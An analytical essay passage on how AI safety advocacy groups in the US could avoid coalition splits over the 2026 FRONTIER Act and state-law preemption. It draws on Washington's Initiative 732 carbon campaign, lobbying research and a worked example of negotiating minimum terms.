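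The two camps are closer on AI that builds better AI than on superintelligence. In November Casar named a narrower ban, covering only AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, and Amodei's waiting period is aimed at the same process. A legislator could treat the waiting period as a weak version of that ban and bargain over its length, but no such compromise works between a permanent ban on superintelligence and a plan for building it carefully.

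This disagreement has so far affected only the debate. The ban had not become law by December 2026, and Amodei's plan was an outline for legislation, so Congress has not had to choose between them. If a supervision bill came close to passing, groups that consider superintelligence unacceptable at any level of oversight would have to decide, as critics of Initiative 732 did, whether to oppose it in the hope of getting the law they preferred, and they would believe much more was at stake.

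### Catastrophic risk and present harms

The June draft could easily have set groups concerned with catastrophe against those concerned with present harms. It offered the first group federal audits and incident reports, but the trade included giving up state laws that the second group had worked for. Sacha Haworth, director of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign against the power of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "trades away existing and future child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws."

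Most safety groups rejected the trade. ARI opposed preemption alongside the AFL-CIO and the ACLU. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, argued that states had already done far more for child safety and consumer protection than the draft would. Bullock, whose research is mainly about catastrophic risk, thought it made no political sense to preempt child-safety laws that had powerful supporters in exchange for a bill that did nothing for children.

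Some of this solidarity may have been tactical, since a bill that angers parents' groups and unions is harder to pass. But the two causes are also less distinct than the argument over them implies. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block* lists the top priorities of ARI and similar groups as protecting children from dangerous models, preventing AI-enabled crime, guarding against national security threats and preparing for long-term risks from frontier models. A group with all of these priorities has no clear reason to give up one for another.

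Bullock had predicted that if the preemption clause were narrowed to clearly cover only the three states' frontier safety laws, most of the AI safety community, and others such as child-safety advocates, would support the bill or stay neutral. The reaction to the FRONTIER Act partly matched his prediction. Public Knowledge changed sides once the bill left state laws on children and privacy in place, but ARI still had serious objections.

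The position of labor and civil-rights groups is less clear. The AFL-CIO and the ACLU opposed the June draft's preemption, and neither appears among the supporters Trahan's office quoted in July, but that does not mean they opposed the FRONTIER Act. The June draft included workforce sections, while the new bill rewrote only the Commerce Department portions, so unions probably had less to lose or gain from it.

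Catastrophic risk and child safety have competed for time in the Senate. Cruz, the committee's chairman, canceled a session on AI that he had scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child-safety legislation. Progress on one issue can therefore delay the other even when the groups involved are on good terms. His decision doesn't show that child-safety groups had asked him to put the other bill aside.

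California came closer to a ballot contest, though between an advocacy group and a company. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, proposed a ballot measure on AI and child safety, and OpenAI proposed a rival. The two reportedly merged their proposals in January 2026, so voters never had to choose between them. The Alliance had tried to arrange a similar merger with Carbon Washington in December 2015, but the finished petition drive was an obstacle. The drawback of such a merger is that it lets a company help write the rules for its own products.

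Cooperation on present harms helped change the federal bill. Safety groups, unions, civil-liberties advocates and consumer groups all objected to the same clause in June, and the sponsors narrowed it in July. If the safety groups had accepted the original exchange, Trahan and Obernolte could have said that the people most worried about AI supported the June draft, and would have had less reason to rewrite it.

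## How AI safety groups could prevent or contain such splits

AI safety groups still have time to settle the kind of differences that Washington's carbon campaigners confronted too late. The FRONTIER Act was still changing in November 2026, when Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Groups can use that time in several ways, but some of these approaches could also suppress objections that would improve the bill.

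### Joint drafting

Carbon Washington wrote Initiative 732 before looking for allies, and by then it could no longer change the wording. If the groups had drafted it together, they could have added a few lines to help the low-income households that the tax credit missed.

Members of Congress can publish a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan argued that an AI law would last only if both parties wrote it. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the revised bill, according to Obernolte's office. Advocacy groups had less influence at the start. Roll Call reported that Trahan had already faced pushback over preemption, but the June draft still contained a broad preemption clause.

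Which organizations a coalition invites may matter more than how many. Geoffrey Lorenz's *Prioritized Interests* (2017) defines "interest diversity" as the variety of industries, causes and social identities that a set of organizations represents. A bill's net interest diversity is its supporters' diversity minus its opponents'.

Lorenz summarized the main results in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. The study covered more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014 and used interest groups' public positions for and against each one. Committees were more likely to take up bills with diverse support. Large coalitions did worse than small ones, other things being equal, and campaign contributions made no detectable difference. The 2017 tax cuts passed even though more organizations opposed than supported them. Lorenz attributes this to the wider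 range of interests that the supporters represented.

Lorenz's explanation is that committee time is scarce and chairs want to spend it on bills that can pass. Support from very different groups suggests that a bill will appeal to many legislators. If that is right, a tenth AI safety group adds little to a coalition that already has nine, while a union or a parents' organization adds a lot. Persuading a union to stop opposing a bill could also help, even if the union never endorses it, because the opposition would become less diverse.

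The study shows an association, which may partly reflect groups choosing to endorse bills that already look likely to advance. A bill that gets through committee also still has several steps to pass before it becomes law. But as Lorenz's explanation predicts, the association was stronger under divided government, when bills need support from both parties.

Federal agencies also seem to respond to diversity. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Maraam Dwidar (2021) examined comments that organizations co-signed on nearly 350 proposed federal rules from 2005 to 2015. Agencies favored the recommendations of coalitions that mixed different kinds of organizations, but not those of bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions.

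This matters for AI because much of the FRONTIER Act's effect would depend on later rules. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the July bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering the minimum content of companies' safety frameworks, the licensing of auditors, and which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties. A coalition that broke up after the vote in Congress would lose its influence over all three.

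Joint drafting is slow, and every partner may want something in return. The Alliance spent more than a year on Initiative 1631, and the measure's exemptions for industry gave opponents their best argument. AI groups may not have that long, so they might do better to draft together only the clauses most likely to divide them.

### Written minimum terms

Washington's justice groups put their demands in writing in 2014, but their principles were broad enough to support arguments both for and against Initiative 732. A minimum term is useful in a negotiation only if a reader can check it against the text of a bill.

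Bullock proposed one such term in his July essay, calling "one-to-one preemption" a very reasonable compromise. States would give up their laws on catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reports, and the federal government would regulate those same three subjects instead. Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." Steinhauser's test is harder to apply than Bullock's because people have to agree on how much each law protects, not just which subjects it covers.

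ARI comes close to listing such terms in its statement on the FRONTIER Act, where it makes four specific objections about timing, expiry, whistleblowers and release decisions. But it doesn't say there which changes would be enough for it to support the bill, so a sponsor who fixed three of the four problems could not be sure of getting its support.

A group's true minimum is the value it can expect from waiting. On the scale used earlier, a group with an even chance of getting a law worth 130 after a three-year delay should accept any bill worth more than about 55. It has an incentive to tell the sponsors its minimum is 80, because it might then get 80. If several groups exaggerate, there may be no bill that meets all their published terms, even though some bill would meet their real minimums.

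Groups could reduce this risk by exchanging terms privately before they publish anything. Private terms are easier to revise, since a group that has told its members it will never accept something will find it embarrassing to accept it later. Groups could also separate the changes they need from the ones they would merely like, and they should say what they will do if they get the changes they need.

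### Positions short of opposition

Positions such as the Sierra Club's "Do Not Support" had little practical use in 2016, on a ballot that offered only Yes and No.

A conditional position is more useful in a legislature because legislators can meet the condition by amending the bill. A group can request the same change with "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended", but legislators will expect it to act differently if the change isn't made. A group that would rather have the unamended bill than no bill should choose "support if amended".

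AVERI, the auditing research institute, came close to "support if amended" in July, when it praised the FRONTIER Act but wanted state laws to stay in force until federal ones were ready. AVERI's policy director, Nat Purser, said in *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, that the narrower preemption should give people confidence that Congress was "worth engaging."

The sponsors made concessions to critics between June and July, but that is not clear evidence that politely setting conditions works better than opposing a measure outright. The sponsors may have narrowed the clause because of the groups that opposed it, the groups that offered to help, or both.

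Sponsors can also advertise a group's support and play down the condition attached to it. Trahan's office published AVERI's reservations in full, but under a headline about a "broad coalition" that "lauds" the bill. Groups can make this harder by putting the condition in the first sentence of their statements and using the same wording as their partners.

They also need to agree to warn each other before changing position. A promise of two weeks' notice would have given Carbon Washington and the Alliance a chance to talk before the Alliance's memo became another grievance, though it might not have saved their 2015 truce.

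### Polling the whole package

In 2015, Carbon Washington and the Alliance drew opposite conclusions from the same poll because they relied on different questions. A poll can settle such an argument only if both sides agree beforehand which question matters and what result would change their plans.

Support can fall sharply during a campaign, as it did for Initiative 1631, so a shared poll should include the strongest arguments opponents are likely to use, written by someone who wants them to persuade people.

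The poll also has to measure support for the complete deal. In *Public Support for Cross-Issue Compromises in the U.S.*, Hopkins, Lendway and Sigler (2025) surveyed a total of 5,250 people in four surveys about hypothetical deals that combined a liberal policy on one issue with a conservative policy on another. Respondents backed 47 percent of the deals, somewhat less than their opinions of the separate policies would have predicted.

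A bill that combines federal audits with preemption is a deal of this kind. Polls that asked about audits and preemption separately would probably overestimate support for the combination. Hopkins and colleagues also found that people's views on compromise in general could be a misleading guide to how they respond to specific deals, so a poll showing that voters want Congress to "work together on AI" would be of little use.

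Among the political activists surveyed, political donors were less willing to compromise than non-donors. If the same is true of people who fund advocacy groups, a group could lose donations by accepting a deal that most of its sympathizers would like. A shared poll could help its leaders defend the decision.

Even a well-designed poll may not persuade people. Carbon Washington helped design the poll that favored the joint measure, but still rejected the measure in December 2015.

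### Review dates, expiry dates and stronger state laws

Some critics of Initiative 732 feared that lawmakers would never fix it. A review date requires lawmakers or officials to reconsider a law, and an expiry date ends part of the law unless lawmakers act.

The terms of an expiry clause determine which side has to ask Congress to act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, the June draft would have ended both the freeze on state powers and the audit and transparency duties after three years. Companies would then have wanted Congress to renew the freeze, and safety groups would have wanted it to renew the duties. If only the freeze lapsed, companies would have to ask for renewal, and safety groups could demand stricter duties in return. The July bill has no expiry date for preemption, so safety groups would have to persuade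 Congress to revisit a law that companies might want to keep.

The June draft's three-year limit did not win over critics such as ARI, and it did not narrow the clause. A short limit also leaves little time for audits. If private auditors take two years to become established, a three-year law gives them one year of work before Congress has to decide whether to keep them.

The July bill does provide for a form of review. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the market for auditors and on how independent the auditors are of the AI industry. The reports would give Congress evidence for amending the law but would not force it to vote.

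Groups could instead ask for a clause that lets states go further than federal law. Brad Carson of ARI complained that the June draft turned the states' floor into "a federal ceiling," and this clause would prevent that. But companies and Republican sponsors mostly want a federal law to create a single set of rules, which the clause would also prevent, so a group that insists on it for every subject is in effect rejecting the trade.

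The July bill is a partial version, since it would limit states only in the three areas Bullock had named. State attorneys general could also choose to receive safety reports and help enforce the federal duties. The official summary is ambiguous about existing state laws. The clause, as summarized, bars "new substantive obligations," which might suggest that those laws would survive, but the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

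### Companion bills

A coalition can pursue its partners' priorities in separate bills. In 2021, Washington's legislators passed the HEAL Act, a priority of environmental-justice groups, alongside the carbon law.

AI groups could do the same with child safety. A separate federal bill on chatbots and minors could address Bullock's complaint that the June draft did nothing for children, without lengthening the FRONTIER Act.

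The survey by Hopkins and colleagues gives some support for keeping the bills separate. People were less likely to back a deal when it included a loss on an issue they cared about, and more likely when it included a gain. A parents' group whose own bill contains only gains has less reason to fight the other one. But the deals in the survey paired liberal policies with conservative ones. Many people who want AI audits probably want child-safety rules too, so combining those two might lose little support.

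Coalitions can also help groups speak up for people they usually neglect. Groups representing women, people of color, Native nations and the poor often overlook members who face more than one kind of disadvantage. In *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) studied these groups' comments on federal rules and found that they used coalitions to advocate for such members. This suggests that working with others need not narrow a group's agenda.

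Timing is the main weakness of companion bills, because a partner whose bill passes first has less reason to keep helping. Supporters of Washington's carbon bill took that risk when the state Senate passed the environmental-justice bill first. Two bills from the same coalition could also compete for the same few weeks of committee time, as AI and child safety already have in the Senate.

### A trusted mediator

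Sightline was the closest to a neutral expert in the dispute over Initiative 732, but it published its analysis more than a year after the Alliance had ruled out supporting the initiative.

Besides checking facts, a mediator who started earlier could ask each group in confidence for its real minimum terms, then say whether any text would satisfy all of them without revealing who had asked for what. Groups would then have less reason to exaggerate their demands. The mediator could also hold a guarantee, such as the deposit that the established groups offered in December 2015.

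The evidence for this remedy comes mostly from groups failing to use it in time. Every side also needs to trust the mediator, and experts who know AI legislation well tend to have opinions about it. Bullock's legal analysis was useful to supporters and critics of the June draft, but he also argued for a particular outcome. A mediator may also be unable to resolve disputes that are not about facts or hidden terms, such as the one in Washington over fair procedure and fair results.

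### A worked example: safety duties in exchange for preemption

Three hypothetical groups must decide how to respond to a federal bill that creates safety duties and preempts state laws. The first wants auditors to be able to get a model stopped if they find a serious danger. The second works on child safety and will not accept the loss of state laws that protect minors. The third values state laws on catastrophic risk. It wants federal rules to be in force by the time state rules end, and a fixed date on which states regain their powers.

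| Minimum term | June draft | July bill | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Audit group:** a serious finding can stop a model | Unclear | Yes, if the danger is imminent | Yes, if the danger is imminent |
| **Child-safety group:** state laws protecting minors survive | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| **State-law group:** no gap in protection | No | No | Yes |
| **State-law group:** states regain their powers on a fixed date | Yes | No | Yes |

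The audit group has good reason to prefer the July bill. Bullock had complained that the June draft was unclear about what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. Under the July bill, an auditor who decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, at first for up to 45 days. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day.

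The child-safety group can also accept the July bill, because the bill expressly preserves laws protecting minors. The group need not endorse the audits and could stay neutral.

The state-law group's first objection is about timing. Suppose the state laws are worth 10 points a year and the federal duties would be worth 15, but only from the third year, when auditors are ready. If preemption starts at once, the public loses 10 points in each of the first two years and gains 5 in each later year, so the bill does not make up the loss until the end of the sixth year. If the whole law expired after three years, as the main provisions of the June draft would have, the net loss would be 15 points.

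The amended bill solves this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal counterpart is working. Incident reporting might move to the federal government within months, and audits a year or two later. AVERI and ARI both wanted a similar change. With the amendment, the public in the example loses nothing in the first two years and gains 5 points a year after that.

An expiry date for preemption is harder to agree on. The state-law group would want preemption to end after three years while the federal duties continue, but companies would want it to be permanent. The groups could offer companies five years of preemption, counted from the day federal audits begin, in exchange for duties that do not expire. The audit group would then keep its audits even after preemption ended, as the state-law group wants.

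The state-law group should accept five years of preemption only if it doubts that much stricter state laws are coming soon. If state laws would otherwise stay as they are, preemption would gain the public 25 points over the five years. But if states would otherwise pass laws worth 25 points a year from the fourth year on, preemption would gain 5 points in the third year and lose 10 in each of the next four, for a net loss of 35. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills have failed, which is a reason to doubt that such laws are coming, but Bullock expects the politics to change as AI becomes more dangerous.

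The three groups might agree on the amended bill and still fail to get it, because the sponsors and companies also have minimum terms. If the state-law group insisted that states could always pass stronger laws, the groups could not offer preemption in exchange for the duties, and Republicans who wanted one national standard would have little reason to vote for those duties. The groups would then do better to find out early and disagree openly than to spend months drafting a bill that one of them would later oppose.

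### The case against unity

If every group in a coalition has a veto, the bill may contain only what the most cautious group will accept. State AI laws mostly require what leading companies already do, and a coalition formed to defend them could stop asking whether they are strong enough. The groups that called for more in June 2026 got a better bill in July.

Agreed public positions can also hide useful information. ARI warned that preemption would begin years before audits, which was a real defect in a bill that many people were praising. If a coalition had required its members to praise the bill first and raise problems privately, legislators might not have learned of the defect. Groups can reduce this risk by agreeing on how to disagree, for example by criticizing clauses rather than each other's motives, instead of agreeing to keep quiet.

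Radical groups may also make moderate ones look more reasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this idea in two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 people in total. In the climate experiment, participants first read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it held peaceful marches, others that it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. Its goal also varied, from phasing out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years to ending all fossil fuel use within one year.

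Everyone then read the same description of a moderate climate group. Average support for it was 73.2 among people who had read about the radical tactics and 69.3 among the rest, a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. The animal-rights experiment produced an effect of about the same size. Reading about the radical tactics made the moderate group seem less extreme, and people identified with it more. Support for climate policy in general did not fall.

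The radical goal, however, had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. A group that lobbies for a ban on superintelligence has a radical goal but ordinary tactics, so the experiments give little reason to think that its campaign makes audits more popular. The tactics that did help the moderates included violence and property damage, and they reduced support for the group that used them, from 3.9 to 3.0 in the animal-rights experiment.

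Other studies are less consistent. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments. In the first, with 485 people, about a protest over sustainable food at a British university, the presence of radicals raised support for moderates. In the second, with 455 people, about an American campaign against fracking, it only lowered support for the radicals. In six earlier experiments by Willer, Feinberg and Chloe Kovacheff, summarized by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protests made people identify less with the movement behind them.

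Simpson and colleagues warned that their design may have favored a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. They also expected the benefit to shrink if opponents persuaded the public that the two groups were really one. This is a realistic danger for AI safety groups, which often worry about the same catastrophes. None of these experiments tested legislators, who might respond to a proposed ban by treating a licensing bill as the moderate choice or by avoiding the subject.

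The better reason to tolerate disagreement is that groups with different goals can do different jobs. One can explain why a bill is too weak while another negotiates its wording, as long as the critic does not try to defeat a bill it privately prefers to no bill.

### Where the Washington lesson weakens

Carbon Washington had to persuade more than a million and a half voters to accept a fixed text on a fixed date, whereas AI safety groups mostly have to persuade a few dozen legislators who can change a bill's text at any time. Written terms and conditional support are therefore more useful in AI policy than they were in the last year of the Initiative 732 campaign, and voter polls are less useful.

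Legislators also have disagreements that advocacy groups cannot settle. After the Senate talks stalled, Cantwell published her own principles, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that she wanted the federal government to have a role in testing. United safety groups could tell senators which deals they would support, but the groups could not decide which senator should write the bill.

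Initiative 732's defeat left Washington with no carbon price, but when a federal AI bill stalls, the state laws stay in force. A group that values those laws therefore loses less and has less reason to compromise for the sake of unity. The downside of waiting, according to Bullock, is that the executive branch keeps improvising.

The damage from a split is also harder to see in Congress than in a ballot campaign. Election results showed how far short Initiative 732 fell, but a committee chairman who decides not to take up a bill may never explain why, so AI groups could hurt a bill's chances by quarreling and never find out.

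Washington's experience is most comparable to that of states where citizens can put AI laws on the ballot, as Common Sense Media and OpenAI both proposed to do in California. A campaign in such a state would need to hear its allies' objections before it finalized the text and began collecting signatures.
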